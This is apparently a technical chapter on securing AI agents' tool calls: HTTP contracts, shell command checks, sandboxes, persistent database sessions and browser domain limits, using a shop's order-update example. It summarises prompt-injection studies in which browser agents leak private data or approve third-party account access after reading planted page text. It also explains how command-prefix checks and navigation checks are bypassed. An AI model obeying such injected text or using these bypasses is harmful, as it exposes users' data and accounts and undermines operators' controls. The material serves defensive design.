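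Rules like this also block harmless input, which tempts people to switch them off. IBM's *input validation* describes software that rejects tool descriptions containing certain shell characters, including the greater-than sign, which Markdown uses to mark quotations. As a result, some tools with ordinary descriptions fail to register. An administrator can edit the character list or turn refusals into warnings, but disabling the check is quickest. Grith's *Argument length & structure* describes a softer check, which adds 2.0 to a risk score when a file path contains a shell character but does not block the action for that reason alone.

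When the runtime knows where a value is going, encoding the value is generally better than refusing or scoring it. For example, ToolClad escapes each value in the body of a web request as JSON, so a quotation mark in a customer's name stays part of the name and can't end the field early.

### Requests over HTTP

A one-shot tool can send a web request instead of starting a program. The contract fixes the method, the address and the headers, and the agent supplies only the values that go into them. The contract can also refer to a secret, such as an API key, by name. ToolClad's runtime reads the secret from an environment variable after the model has proposed the call, and returns an error if the variable is missing. Because the model never receives the secret, injected text can't make the model reveal it.

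The key also has to stay out of the result. One of ToolClad's examples puts a key in the web address. In version 1.9.1, Symbi inserted the key, sent the request and then returned the complete address to the model in the evidence envelope. A key in a header would have been safer, because the envelope didn't contain the headers.

The same version filled in the agent's values first and then replaced any secret's name in the whole text with the secret itself. A value containing such a name in the right notation would have put the secret into the request, but the notation needs curly brackets, which were banned. A safer design would look for secrets' names only in the text that the contract's author wrote.

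An agent that can choose the address of a request poses another risk. The runtime often sits inside a company's network, where it can reach servers that outsiders can't. On many cloud machines, one special address hands out credentials to any program that asks. Tricking a server into making such requests is called server-side request forgery. ToolClad's documentation says that its HTTP form blocks the local machine, private networks and these cloud addresses. The HTTP code in version 1.9.1 contained no such check, but version 1.14.2 of Symbi includes a module for the purpose, with three parts:

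- **A check of the written address.** The module refuses anything other than HTTP or HTTPS, and any numeric address that isn't public. It also recognises unusual spellings, since many systems accept an address written as a single large number or in hexadecimal.
- **A check of the looked-up address.** A domain name can point to a public server during the first check and to a private one a moment later. The module therefore removes private addresses from the answer when the program looks up the name to connect.
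- **No automatic redirects.** Otherwise an approved public server could forward the request to an internal one.

Developers can turn redirects back on while keeping the filter on name lookups. They should then repeat the written check at every redirect, because a numeric address needs no lookup and so bypasses the filter.

The shop's order server probably has a private address, so if this protection always blocks private addresses, it would also block the legitimate request to change order 4821. The danger comes from letting the agent choose the server. If the contract fixes the server and the agent supplies only two numbers, a private address is no threat, and a sensible policy would allow that one server by name.

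Activepieces, which makes an automation platform, advises customers who run untrusted code to use a firewall or similar network control as the real boundary and to treat the application's own address check as an extra layer. A firewall also covers programs that send their own requests without using the runtime's HTTP code.

### Tools on another server

In the MCP-proxy form, the runtime passes the call to a tool on another server through the Model Context Protocol. The contract specifies the server and the tool, and can rename arguments to match the server's. The runtime can check every value before sending it, but can't check what the server does with it. ToolClad's envelope gives such a call the status "delegated". In version 1.9.1 of Symbi, this meant only that the runtime had built the request, which another component was supposed to send. For an investigator, that status is not proof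 that the address changed.

The operator of the other server can also change a tool after the shop has reviewed it. A tool that updates addresses might gain a new argument or start notifying the customer, while the shop's contract still lists the same name. *ToolContractGate* (2026) deals with part of this problem by keeping a trusted, versioned contract for each tool. At startup, the system checks the integrity of the server's published interface description, and it then runs ten fixed checks on every request.

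In a test with 35 deliberately unsafe cases and ten safe ones, ToolContractGate detected every fault and allowed all the safe cases. It blocked 29 of the unsafe requests, sent three for review and gave only a warning for the other three. The 900 reported evaluations cover only these 45 cases, each run in four modes and five configurations. The author constructed the cases and leaves checks on what tools actually do to future work, so a server that changed its code but kept its description would pass. Because the description is checked at startup, later changes to it would also go unchecked until the next restart.

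### When the model writes the command

Coding agents don't fit well into contracts like these. They compile programs, search files and run tests, and nobody can list in advance every command a project will need. Their runtimes therefore offer a shell tool whose main argument is a command written by the model. The runtime has to determine what the command will do before the shell interprets it.

A simple way to control such a tool is a list of command beginnings, for instance to allow anything that starts with `git status` and refuse anything that starts with `git push`. But a shell lets one line contain several commands, so a line can begin with the permitted words and end with the forbidden ones. The tests for Sofos, a small coding agent for the terminal, preserve a history of such problems:

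- The check for `git push` has to look after semicolons and pipes, inside brackets, and inside substitutions, where a shell runs one command to produce text for another.
- A path leading out of the project folder used to get through when it was part of an option, because the check treated the whole option as one word.
- A full path to a system file also got through inside an option, because the check skipped every word that began with a hyphen.
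- An older rule against two consecutive dots, meant to stop paths to parent folders, also blocked git's harmless notation for a range of versions.

Sofos now handles all of these cases, but each fix covers a form of command that somebody has already thought of. A shell can also assemble a command from pieces while it runs, in which case the forbidden words never appear in the text.

Even a perfect reading of the command would leave a larger gap, because a command can run code that doesn't appear in its text. The structural check in Sofos accepts `cargo test` and `npm test`, which run a project's tests, although a separate permission system still decides whether they may run. Any coding agent needs commands like these, but they execute whatever code the tests contain, and the agent may have written that code a minute earlier. A test could push files to a remote server without `git push` appearing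 in the command.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) presents the Open Agent Trust System (OATS), which is separate from Wanger's specification. OATS sorts commands by their likely consequences into 33 classes, including reading credentials, destroying data, changing software dependencies and deploying a program. The gate then bases its decision on the class, the resource, the agent's track record and the operator's policy. Commands that match no rule go into a general class for shell execution, so the policy still covers them.

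Classifying commands lets operators forbid the destruction of data without naming every command that destroys it, as they would have to with a list of prefixes. The general class carries much of the risk, though. Refusing it blocks a lot of ordinary work, but allowing it also permits harmful commands that were not recognised as belonging to another class.

### What a sandbox adds

A file and network sandbox can restrict a command without interpreting it. The operating system or a virtual machine checks each attempt to open a file or make a connection, and applies the same limits to any processes the command starts. For example, if a coding agent may write only to its project folder and has no network access, any command that tries to push files to a remote server fails when it tries to connect, whether it is `git push`, `cargo test` or something assembled at run time.

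An agent can still do harm inside a sandbox. It can delete the whole project, or put a flaw in code that somebody later runs elsewhere. If it needs to download packages, the operator has to open a route to at least one server, and data may leave by that route. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes & isolation* says, "A sandbox does not prove that code is safe." Command rules are therefore still useful inside a sandbox, for example to require approval before the agent deletes files, as long as nobody relies on them as the outer boundary.

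The word "sandbox" can also describe much weaker protection. Version 1.11.0 of Symbi includes a native sandbox that runs code directly on the host and limits the resources it can use. According to a comment in the source code, this gives "minimal security isolation" and should be used only in trusted development environments. A memory limit would stop a runaway program from using up the machine's memory, but would not stop it from reading a password file.

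InfoQ's gateway creates a fresh Kubernetes namespace (a separate area within a cluster of machines) for each job and deletes it afterwards. The article acknowledges that the demonstration lacks network rules and narrowly limited service accounts for the namespace. In the published code, the command that changes the infrastructure also refers to neither the namespace nor the approved plan, and applies whatever is in a fixed folder. Deleting the namespace therefore doesn't undo changes the command made elsewhere, and the policy check doesn't guarantee that the approved plan is the one that ran.

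## Persistent sessions

A database transaction is a group of changes that the database keeps together (a commit) or discards together (a rollback). With a transaction, the shop's agent could change the address on order 4821, check the result, and only then commit the change. Separate one-shot calls can't do this, because the database rolls back an open transaction when the program that opened it exits. An agent also relies on state that exists only in a running process when it steps through a program in a debugger, works on a remote machine after logging in, or watches a long job and reacts to its output.

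Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Linglong Agent Service*, tested what happens without a persistent process. They used scripts instead of a model to drive their runtime, which carries out tool calls on remote machines. When each step ran in a fresh process, the scripts failed all four trials of every task whose state lived inside a process, including a debugger session and an open database session. They passed every task that could keep its state in a file, a database or a network service. Two of the failed tasks produced no error message. In one, the change of directory didn't carry over to the next call, so the script wrote its file in the wrong folder.

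Sessions are mainly useful when the next input depends on the last output. If all the steps are known in advance, a single scripted call can replace the session. In the same tests, one such call completed a sequence of debugger commands in 29 milliseconds, compared with 573 milliseconds in an open terminal.

### What a pseudo-terminal carries

Many interactive programs are designed for a keyboard and a screen. A pseudo-terminal imitates both with a pair of connected endpoints. The program uses one endpoint as its terminal, and the runtime writes input to the other and reads output from it. Calute, a Python package for managing such sessions, calls the runtime's endpoint the master side. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which compares people and agents using text-based applications, a person's physical keystrokes and an agent's virtual ones reach the program over the same channel.

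The output is harder to use than the result of a one-shot call. It arrives as one stream that mixes prompts, echoed input, colour codes and results. The tool cleat structures this stream for agents. Its developers point out that the stream doesn't mark where one command's output ends or contain the exit code, so the runtime has to infer both.

### EnIGMA and later debugging agents

EnIGMA, a 2024 system, gave agents interactive programs for cybersecurity tasks. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes its design as a set of "Interactive Agent Tools" that wrap command-line utilities such as the debugger GDB. The paper cites EnIGMA and a later system, debug-gym, as evidence that agents working alone with a debugger easily use up their budget or get stuck in unproductive loops.

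*debug-gym* (2025) gave agents pdb, the standard Python debugger, for repairing programs. One version withheld the debugger until the agent had tried five rewrites, because early rewrites were often useful. Xiang and colleagues show that line-by-line debugging suits models badly because each small command requires a full model call and reveals only a fragment of the program's state. In their example, an agent made 29 debugger calls without clear progress. They built an interface that summarises a whole function call at once, and a basic agent using it solved 63.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, at an average cost of $1.28 per problem.

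*Pdb or Not to Be* (Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee, 2026) is the most direct test of whether keeping a debugger open helps. It compared an agent that had a shell with one that had a persistent debugger, kept nearly everything else the same, and ran both three times on all 500 problems. With the model Nemotron-3-Ultra, the shell agent solved 56.7 percent on average and the debugger agent 49.6 percent. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 56.7 and 40.3 percent.

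In a single pair of runs, the debugger agent solved some problems that the shell agent missed, but Magnuson and colleagues attribute most of this to chance. Two shell runs together solved more problems than one shell run plus one debugger run. An agent with both tools did no better than one with the shell alone. The models may have had more training with shells, and the benchmark contains few large repairs, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit on harder bugs. Earlier work that Magnuson and colleagues summarise found that training improves debugger use, and that a specialised subagent can gain from a debugger when the main agent doesn't.

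Research has moved from single debuggers to the whole command line. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench that treat terminal work as a skill to train and measure in its own right. It also notes that a persistent workspace lets an agent build on earlier progress but can carry earlier errors forward. The debugging results give operators a reason to open a session only for tasks that need one.

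### A governed session for the shop

*ToolClad* lets a contract's author specify how a session starts, what the agent may do in it, and when it ends. The shop could write the following contract for a PostgreSQL database and its client, psql. It omits the types of the arguments, which are the same two whole numbers as in the one-shot version.

```toml
[tool]
name = "orders_db"
mode = "session"
binary = "psql"

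[session]
startup_command = "psql --pset=pager=off orders"
ready_pattern = "orders=[*!]?>\\s*$"
startup_timeout_seconds = 30
idle_timeout_seconds = 300
max_interactions = 50

[session.commands.begin]
pattern = "BEGIN;"
description = "Open a transaction"

[session.commands.set_address]
pattern = "UPDATE orders SET address_id = {address_id} WHERE id = {order_id};"
description = "Choose a saved address for one order"
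risk_tier = "medium"
```

The complete contract would also declare commands to view an order, commit and roll back. The runtime starts psql and waits up to 30 seconds for text matching the ready pattern, which describes psql's prompt. Each declared command becomes a separate tool, so the agent gets `orders_db.set_address` but no general way to type into psql. Cedar evaluates every interaction, so permission for one command doesn't cover the next. The session closes after 300 seconds without activity or after 50 interactions. These two limits and the 30-second startup limit come from ToolClad's own example, a Metasploit session. The evidence envelope adds a session identifier, an interaction count and a timestamped transcript.

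The agent's values now enter SQL, the database's language, but the documented list of banned characters is better suited to a command shell. It omits the apostrophe, which ends a text string in SQL. If the contract accepted an address in single quotes, the apostrophe in "St John's Road" would end the string early and psql would treat the rest as part of the command, which an attacker could exploit. Whole numbers avoid the problem, and psql can also quote a variable's value correctly. Programs without such a feature need a validator written for their own language.

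### Raw keystrokes and fresh shells

*terminal-mcp* gives an agent far more freedom by letting it send a line of text, raw bytes, control characters or keys such as Up and Enter. In a typical shell, pressing Up and then Enter repeats the previous command. A gate cannot determine the effect of those two keys without the command history.

The package refuses to start psql, GDB or SSH directly as a session's shell. Its instructions tell the agent to start an ordinary shell and run the program from there, so the rule doesn't limit which programs run in a session. The security rules require a user's consent for destructive operations but exempt work on remote machines, unless it writes to the local disk or opens a connection back. An agent could therefore need consent to delete a file on a developer's laptop but not on the shop's live server.

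Some agents send keystrokes in batches. Terminus 2, whose prompt appears in *Terminal-World* (2026), has the model list keystrokes with a waiting time after each, one second by default. If a command takes longer than expected, the next keystrokes may reach a program that isn't ready for them. *terminal-mcp* warns agents against sending batches and tells them to read the screen after every input.

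mini-SWE-agent takes the opposite approach and runs every action as an independent process. Its developers say that this makes the agent easy to put in a sandbox. It also removes most of the hidden state that this section is about, although files and databases still change. Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting coding agents to editors, starts each command in a new terminal but still lets the agent follow its output and control the process, which suits a long build or test run.

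A runtime causes problems when it switches between the two designs without reporting it. In one of the tests by Zhang and Jiang, the first 10 of 40 new sessions received a persistent terminal. The other 30 fell back to a fresh process for each call, and nothing in the responses showed the difference. Suppose that happened in the shop. The agent opens a transaction, but psql exits and the transaction is lost. The next call starts psql again and changes the address permanently, so a later rollback has nothing to undo. A runtime that can't provide a requested session should return an error.

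### One update, four effects

Suppose the gate has approved `set_address` for order 4821 and address 302. The runtime types exactly the same line into psql each time, but the result depends on the session:

| State of the session | Effect of the update |
|---|---|
| Connected to the test database | A practice copy changes, and the parcel still goes to the old address |
| Connected to the live database with no open transaction | The change is permanent as soon as the command succeeds |
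| Connected to the live database inside a transaction | The agent can still roll the change back, and other users can't read it until the agent commits |
| Inside a transaction in which an earlier command failed | PostgreSQL refuses the update until the agent ends the transaction |

The tool's name and arguments are identical in all four cases, so a gate that receives nothing else must give the same answer four times. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents based on small language models, expresses the same dependence formally for a persistent Python interpreter:

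S′ = exec(c, N, S)

Here c is the code, N is the set of built-in functions the interpreter offers, and S is the session's state, such as the values of its variables. Running the code produces a new state, S′, which the next piece of code starts from. A tool contract limits c, but it doesn't limit S unless somebody adds a check for it.

### The state a gate needs

For most sessions, the gate needs at least five facts:

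| State | What depends on it | Where the runtime can look |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Which machine or database the input changes | The server's list of open connections |
| User | What the program has permission to do | The same list, which gives the login name |
| Directory | Which file a relative path refers to | The operating system's record of the process |
| Environment | Default servers, program locations and keys | The values set at the start |
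| Open transaction | Whether a rollback is still possible | The server's list of open connections |

These sources can miss changes made during a session. PostgreSQL's list shows the name used to log in, even if the session has since switched to another role. On Linux, the usual record of a process's environment shows the values it started with and may not include later changes. Such changes accumulate easily in *Orchestral AI* (2026), a framework with persistent terminals, because if an agent changes directory or sets a variable in one call, the change is still in force in the next.

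Checking from inside the session is less reliable. In one set of trials, Zhang and Jiang sent scripts through a chain of logins to write a file on a particular host. In all eight trials, the scripts wrote the file on the wrong host, although the expected text was on the screen, the file's content was correct and the prompt looked normal. Zhang and Jiang had included a one-line command to identify the current host, but the wrong interpreter echoed it back. In another test, the prompt again looked normal after a change of user, but an attempt to write in the previous user's folder failed.

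However, an outside check has to query something that can show the result in question. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a system that types the agent's commands into a terminal and can also run separate commands that return exit codes. Those exit codes show whether the separate commands succeeded, not whether the earlier typed command did. For the shop, a second database connection can read the first connection's status, but it can't read an address that the first hasn't yet committed.

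Once the runtime has these facts, it can pass them to Cedar. The `session` values in this rule are the shop's own addition to the context:

```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support",
  action == Action::"set_address",
  resource
)
when {
  context.tool_input.order_id == 4821 &&
  context.session.database == "orders" &&
  context.session.user == "support_agent" &&
  context.session.transaction == "open"
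};
```

Declared commands make this much easier. If the agent can't switch databases, change user or set variables, the runtime only needs to check these at the start. After that, only the transaction state can change, and only through a few known commands and errors. With raw keystrokes, the runtime would have to work out the effect of anything the agent might type, which amounts to reimplementing the program's interpreter.

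*CLI-Anything* (2026) builds command-line controls for ordinary applications and keeps the project and session state in files that an agent or a gate can inspect. It also provides a history for undoing changes, dry runs for testing them and locks that prevent simultaneous writing. This works for a document or a video project, but an undo history can't bring back a parcel that has been sent. The files are also useful to the gate only if they match the running program's state.

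### What counts as one interaction

ToolClad's Metasploit example declares a single command that chooses a module, sets a target and runs the module. One policy decision and one human approval cover all three steps, which is sensible because a reviewer can't judge the last step without the first two. But if the program fails to load the new module and carries on, it may run whichever module an earlier interaction selected.

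A PostgreSQL transaction protects against this because, after an error, it rejects further changes and turns a later commit into a rollback. In programs without this protection, the author can split the command and have the runtime check the output after each part. The approval should still cover the whole sequence so that reviewers don't have to approve fragments.

Lines of input are also a poor unit to check, because an SQL command ends at a semicolon and can span several lines. The first line might set an address, and the second might limit the change to order 4821. If the second line contains only a semicolon, the command changes every order in the shop. A gate that checks each line separately could approve the first line before the agent sends the second. The gate should wait for the complete command, and it should split a line that contains several commands.

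*ToolClad*'s ban on line breaks keeps a value from starting a new line, but an unclosed quotation mark can still leave the program waiting for more text. The next approved command then becomes part of that text instead of running. psql changes its prompt while it waits, so a precise ready pattern lets the runtime detect the problem.

An input may also reach a different program from the one the gate checked it for. When a result is too long for the screen, psql normally opens a pager, a separate program for scrolling through text, and the next input goes there. The shop's start-up command turns the pager off. psql, GDB and many text editors also have a command that opens a system shell or runs a command in one. A policy that lets an agent type anything into psql therefore also lets it do whatever psql's operating-system user can do in a shell.

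To block such routes, EffGen removes seven built-in functions from its Python interpreter, including those that open files, import modules and run text as code. This stops the obvious routes, but the remaining Python objects may still give access to the same abilities. Declared commands are stricter because the agent can't enter the shell command at all. With raw input, the operator has to assume that the agent can reach a shell, and has to rely on a sandbox around the whole session.

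### Deciding that a step has finished

The runtime must detect when psql has finished one command before it sends the next. It usually waits for a prompt, but ordinary output can contain the same characters. In one of *terminal-mcp*'s recipes, the runtime waits for a dollar sign because many shell prompts end with one. A list of orders with prices in dollars would match immediately. A customer could also copy the database prompt into a delivery note, and the runtime might then return half a result and send the next command too early.

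Requiring the prompt to be at the end of the output helps, although a program may pause just after printing text that matches it. It is safer to give each session a long random prompt, which psql allows, and remove it from the text that the model reads. Data that was already stored can't contain the new prompt. But the prompt must stay secret, and a program that can read psql's settings could still print it.

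cleat has the shell itself emit invisible marks around each command and uses them to report the output, the exit code and whether the command has completed. The marks come from the shell, so they don't separate one SQL command from the next inside psql. Any program in the terminal can print the same codes, so a hostile program could forge them.

Other runtimes fall back on a timeout when output pauses. *session.rs*, the session manager in the agent program synaps_cli, returns when it detects a prompt or when output has stopped for a set time. It reports "active" in both cases and when it truncates long output, so the agent can't tell a finished command from a slow one. Separate status values would fix this.

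Guessing when the prompt is ready is slow as well as unreliable. Zhang and Jiang measured 4.6 seconds for a seven-step interpreter session with their product's default method, and 0.57 seconds when they specified the prompt. When a script logged in to another machine or started a new interpreter, the default method took about six seconds to recognise that the new prompt was ready. Developers may be tempted to shorten the timeout to avoid such delays, which makes early returns more likely.

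For databases, using a database library is better than reading a terminal. PostgreSQL's protocol ends each exchange with a message that shows the server is ready and whether a transaction is open or has failed. A runtime that uses a library gets both facts without matching text. Pseudo-terminals are best kept for programs that offer no such interface.

### Work that continues between checks

The gate checks an input before the runtime sends it, but the program may keep working long after the call returns. Zhang and Jiang ran a command that needed more time than its limit allowed. The call returned after three seconds with a success status code, but the command kept running and created its file later. Disconnecting the client during a twelve-second command didn't stop the work either, and the next call in that terminal had to wait up to seven seconds for the command to finish.

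To keep a retry from conflicting with unfinished work, the runtime should mark the session as busy, interrupt the command, and accept no further input until it has confirmed that the work has stopped. Killing the local program does not always stop the work. If the runtime kills psql during a long update, the PostgreSQL server may not detect the disconnection until it tries to send the result, by which time it may have committed the change.

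The server should therefore enforce its own time limit on each command. PostgreSQL has such a setting, but a user can change it within a session, so the limit is reliable only if the declared commands don't let the agent change it. Even then, the limit doesn't cover work that the command hands to another system, such as a queued email.

Some inputs start work that continues over time. For example, psql can repeat a query at regular intervals, and a shell can leave jobs running in the background. One approval then covers later effects, possibly in changed conditions. The simplest policy is to declare no such commands. If the job is the whole purpose of the session, the runtime can give it an identifier, a deadline and a stop command, and record each result separately.

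### Hostile text in the output

Session output can harm both the terminal that displays it and the model that reads it. Terminals process escape codes, invisible sequences that change colours, move the cursor or, in some terminals, copy text to the clipboard. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how prompt injection could make a model emit such codes through a command-line tool, leaking data or interfering with the user's terminal. As a remedy, it reports converting non-printing characters into visible notation.

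synaps_cli strips escape codes from the output and blocks the escape character in the agent's input when the model writes it in a common coded form. Stripping has a side effect, though. A program can print a sentence and then overwrite it, so a person looking at the screen no longer sees it, but the sentence remains in the stripped text that the model reads. An investigator needs the original characters, in a visible encoding, as well as a picture of the final screen.

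Neither treatment affects an ordinary sentence. If a customer writes an instruction to the agent in a delivery note, a query for the whole order puts that note into the model's context. The shop can declare a command that returns only the order number, its status and the address number, so the output can't include the note. If the agent has to read the note to do its job, the gate's check on the next action has to limit the damage instead.

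### Credentials, limits and teardown

A session usually stays logged in until it closes. Under ToolClad's example limits, an agent could space its 50 interactions nearly 300 seconds apart and keep the login open for about four hours. The shop should add a limit on total time, close the session as soon as the agent finishes, and give each task a database user with access only to the records it needs.

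Changing the password doesn't end a session that is already open. To withdraw access, an operator has to terminate the connection on the server or remove the user's permissions there. Starting a session can also expose the password. *terminal-mcp* has the agent type passwords as input for SSH and administrator commands and records all input in its audit log, so an ordinary log file may contain them. The runtime should supply the password through a separate channel that the model can't read and the transcript doesn't record.

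Keys can also leak to programs that don't need them. OpenOxide's *Command Execution* warns that a command may inherit the agent's own API key through an environment variable. Passing only a short list of approved variables to the session prevents this. The program still needs some credentials of its own, and any way of reaching a shell may expose them.

Limits on the number of sessions are easy to get wrong. synaps_cli has a limit, but its manager counts only the sessions on a list and removes a session from that list while handling its input, so several busy sessions can take the total above the limit. The clean-up task, which looks for idle sessions every 30 seconds, uses the same list. Open Relay's *ARCHITECTURE PTY* describes a background service that owns each terminal so that the session survives when a user disconnects. That is convenient for people, but an agent's access doesn't end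 when it disconnects.

Simply killing psql is a poor way to finish, because the server will discard an uncommitted address even though the transcript shows a successful update. Leaving the session open is also harmful. An unfinished transaction can hold a lock on order 4821, and an employee who tries to edit the order will have to wait. For the shop, a safe teardown could go as follows:

1. The runtime refuses new input and waits for the current command, or interrupts it after a deadline.
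2. It checks the transaction's status and rolls back anything the agent hasn't committed. It must never commit on the agent's behalf.
3. It asks psql to exit, then kills any processes that remain in the session's group.
4. It confirms on the server that the connection has gone, and withdraws the temporary user's access.
5. It opens a fresh connection with a separate read-only login, reads the address on order 4821 and stores the result with the transcript.

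A process that has detached from the group can survive the third step, so the operator may have to destroy the whole sandbox. If the runtime crashes, it can't carry out any of these steps, so the database server needs its own timeout for idle transactions. The temporary login also needs an expiry date, though this only prevents new connections.

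## Where an agent's browser may go

A browser can go anywhere on the web, whereas a psql session stays connected to the one database named in its start-up command. A single page can also make the browser contact dozens of servers that the agent never named. If the shop lets its agent correct order 4821 through the admin page, the shop has to decide which sites the browser may reach and enforce that decision at a point every request passes through.

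### Origins and cookies

Browsers keep websites apart by origin, the combination of scheme, host and port in a page's address. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, explain the rule by comparing addresses that look nearly alike. The same comparison works for the shop's page at `https://admin.shop.example/orders/4821`:

| Other address | Same origin? |
|---|---|
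| `https://admin.shop.example/refunds` | Yes, because the path doesn't count |
| `http://admin.shop.example/orders/4821` | No, the scheme differs |
| `https://shop.example/orders/4821` | No, the host differs |
| `https://admin.shop.example:8443/orders/4821` | No, the port differs |

The same-origin policy stops a script on one origin from reading another origin's data, so a script on a stranger's page can't read the shop's orders, even if an employee has both pages open. The policy doesn't protect the order form and the refund form from each other, because they share an origin.

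A cookie is a small piece of data that a site stores in the browser, which sends it back with later requests to that site. After an employee logs in, the server uses a cookie to identify the requests that come from that employee. Cookies can cross origin boundaries. For example, a site can share its login cookies across subdomains (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, *SPIDES*, 2026). By default, Chrome withholds cookies from most background requests that another site's page starts, so a hostile page can't easily use the employee's login. Chrome still sends them when somebody opens the site directly, as an agent does.

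### The agent as a channel between sites

The same-origin policy restricts scripts, but it doesn't stop users from copying data between sites themselves. An employee may copy an address from an email into an order form because they have chosen to move that data. An agent can make the same transfer without anyone choosing it, because what it reads on one site stays in its context when it moves to the next.

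Wang and colleagues measured how often browser agents leak private information from one site to another. Their agents handled private information on one mock site, such as a bank or a mailbox, then visited a second mock site containing an injected instruction to post that information. The browser BrowserOS, running GPT-5.4, leaked the data in 3 to 42 percent of runs on Reddit-like pages, depending on the kind of data. On imitation Google Forms, where the attacker controlled the whole page, it leaked the data in 81 to 100 percent of runs. When software refined the injected text, the range on the Reddit-like pages rose to 31 to 73 percent.

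BrowserOS also leaked data without an attacker. When the user asked for a summary of a page that contained a frame from another site, the agent wrote the frame's private data into the outer page in every run. It never copied private data from one page to another when it visited two separate pages in turn and neither contained an injection.

An agent can also use the user's login to act. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes tests in which the user asked for a summary of a page containing a two-sentence note that told the reader to clear an "access review" first. The agent followed the link to another origin and approved a third party's access to the user's account. In a second scenario, the agent registered an address to receive the account's billing events. Without a defence, the unauthorised action went through in all 73 runs across both scenarios. When the note was harmless,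 the agent did not attempt the action in any of 92 runs.

The agent here is a confused deputy, a program that gets its authority from one party and its target from another without checking that the two belong together. It used the user's login to act on a request for approval that came from the page. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was told that only the user's task could authorise an approval, 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded. A check in the receiving service, which compared each request with what the task had named, rejected all 70 attacks and allowed all 73 legitimate actions. Hossen's test service required no password or second confirmation for approvals, so a service that requires either would be harder to exploit.

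### A rule on destinations

Navigation scope is a rule about which destinations the agent's browser may reach. In *ToolClad*, the contract's author sets it with three fields. The shop might let its agent use the admin page and most of its help centre:

```toml
[tool]
name = "orders_admin"
mode = "browser"

[browser.scope]
allowed_domains = ["admin.shop.example", "*.help.shop.example"]
blocked_domains = ["forum.help.shop.example"]
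allow_external = false
```

The allowed list names the domains the agent may visit, and the asterisk stands for any subdomain. The blocked list makes an exception for the forum, where anybody can post. The documentation doesn't define `allow_external`, but the name suggests that `true` would also admit domains that are on neither list, so only the blocked list would restrict the agent. An author should test the setting before relying on it.

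*Building Browser Agents* (2025) recommends strict lists of this kind, enforced in code outside the model. An agent that copies customer records into Salesforce would have network access to those two systems and nothing else. The paper argues that no injected instruction could then make it visit an attacker's site or send data to a third party's server. This holds only if the rule covers every request the browser makes, and a check on ToolClad's `navigate` command covers very few of them:

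| Case | Would a check on `navigate` alone catch it? | Where a complete check must stand |
|---|---|---|
| An allowed site redirects the browser | No, it has only the first address | At the network, on every hop |
| A click leaves the allowed site | No, the command is `click` | On every page load, whatever caused it |
| A page opens a new tab | No | On every tab, before its first request |
| A page embeds a frame from another site | No | At the network, and again before the frame's text reaches the model |
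| A page sends a background request | No | At the network, outside the browser |
| A wildcard admits an unsuitable subdomain | It has the address but approves it | In the list itself |
| An allowed site carries strangers' content | No, the address is correct | On the content and on what the agent does next |

ToolClad's documentation promises to block navigation to disallowed domains, but doesn't specify which of these events count as navigation.

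### Redirects, clicks and background requests

A redirect is a server's instruction to fetch a different address. Many respectable sites have a page that forwards visitors to whatever destination the link contains, so an attacker can route an agent through an allowed site. Checking the final address is too late, because the browser has already sent the request. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a broker for coding agents. The broker checks every redirect and follows it only if the agent could have reached the destination without approval. Its list of allowed destinations also specifies the port, so permission to use one service on a machine doesn't extend to the others.

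OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* describes a check inside the browser-control software that intercepts forbidden page loads, including those in frames, during each click or keypress and for a short time afterwards. Redirect hops can still bypass this check, as can a new tab's first request and page code that runs after that period. Some background requests also escape, including traffic from service workers, which are scripts that a site installs in the browser to handle requests. OpenClaw also checks the final address, but treats this as a way to detect violations rather than prevent them. For complete prevention, its documentation recommends isolating the browser's outgoing traffic or sending it through a proxy that enforces the policy.

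A proxy is an intermediary that the browser's traffic passes through. The operator also has to block direct connections, or some traffic will bypass the proxy. With encrypted pages, a proxy can normally read the host and port but not the rest of the address, which is enough to enforce a list of domains.

It makes sense to keep two lists, a navigation list of pages the agent may open and a network list of hosts those pages need. The network list usually has to be longer, because pages load fonts, images and scripts from other hosts. A strict network list can break the admin page, but each host the shop adds is another place where data can go.

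Chrome is testing a way for a site to declare the second list itself. Under Chrome's *Connection Allowlists origin trial* (2026), a server sends a header listing the addresses its page may contact, and the browser checks navigations, redirects and background requests before connecting. The trial runs from Chrome 148 to 151 and doesn't yet cover workers. The shop could add the header to its own admin page but not to a supplier's site.

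### Wildcards and strangers' content

A wildcard in an allowed list also covers subdomains that don't exist yet. If the shop later opens `returns.help.shop.example` and a contractor runs it, the agent gains access without anybody editing the contract. Wildcard rules also differ between products. In OpenClaw's blocked list, `*.example.com` covers the subdomains but not `example.com` itself, so an operator who wants to block the whole domain must list both. *ToolClad*'s example allows `example.com` and blocks `admin.example.com`. The block is redundant if a plain entry matches only that exact host. If a plain entry also matches subdomains, allowing `example.com` allows its other subdomains too.

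Content written by strangers is harder to deal with because it can appear on sites the agent is supposed to visit. The page for order 4821 may include a delivery note that the customer wrote, and anyone can create a form on Google's own domain. Zverev and colleagues argue that restoring the same-origin policy for agents would not be enough, because an agent can leak private account details by posting them in a public comment on the same site. They also consider it unnecessary, since many ordinary tasks require moving data between sites.

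SPIDES, a system by Zverev and colleagues, has each site's operator label the parts of a page by whether the text is trustworthy and who may read it. It replaces untrusted and confidential parts with placeholders before the model sees the page, and checks the labels before the agent acts. It treats opening an address as sending data. The researchers tested SPIDES on 28 mock websites under the harsh assumption that an attacker could choose a model's output whenever a stranger's text reached that model. SPIDES blocked every attack and completed 67 to 86 percent of ordinary tasks, depending on the model.

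They also tested SOPGuard, Wang and colleagues' defence, which asks the user before data crosses between origins. It had stopped every leak in Wang and colleagues' own benchmark, which contained only leaks between origins. On the new sites, 53 to 73 percent of attacks succeeded against it, because many stayed within one origin or tried to cause a harmful action rather than a leak.

SPIDES requires more human approvals than SOPGuard, averaging 1.84 per completed task against 0.22. It also depends on operators to label their pages, which the shop could do for its admin page but few other sites do now. *Prismata* (2026) infers labels from a page's structure, so it works on existing sites. Some of the inferred labels are wrong, but it includes rules that limit how far a mistake can spread.

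### What loading a page can do

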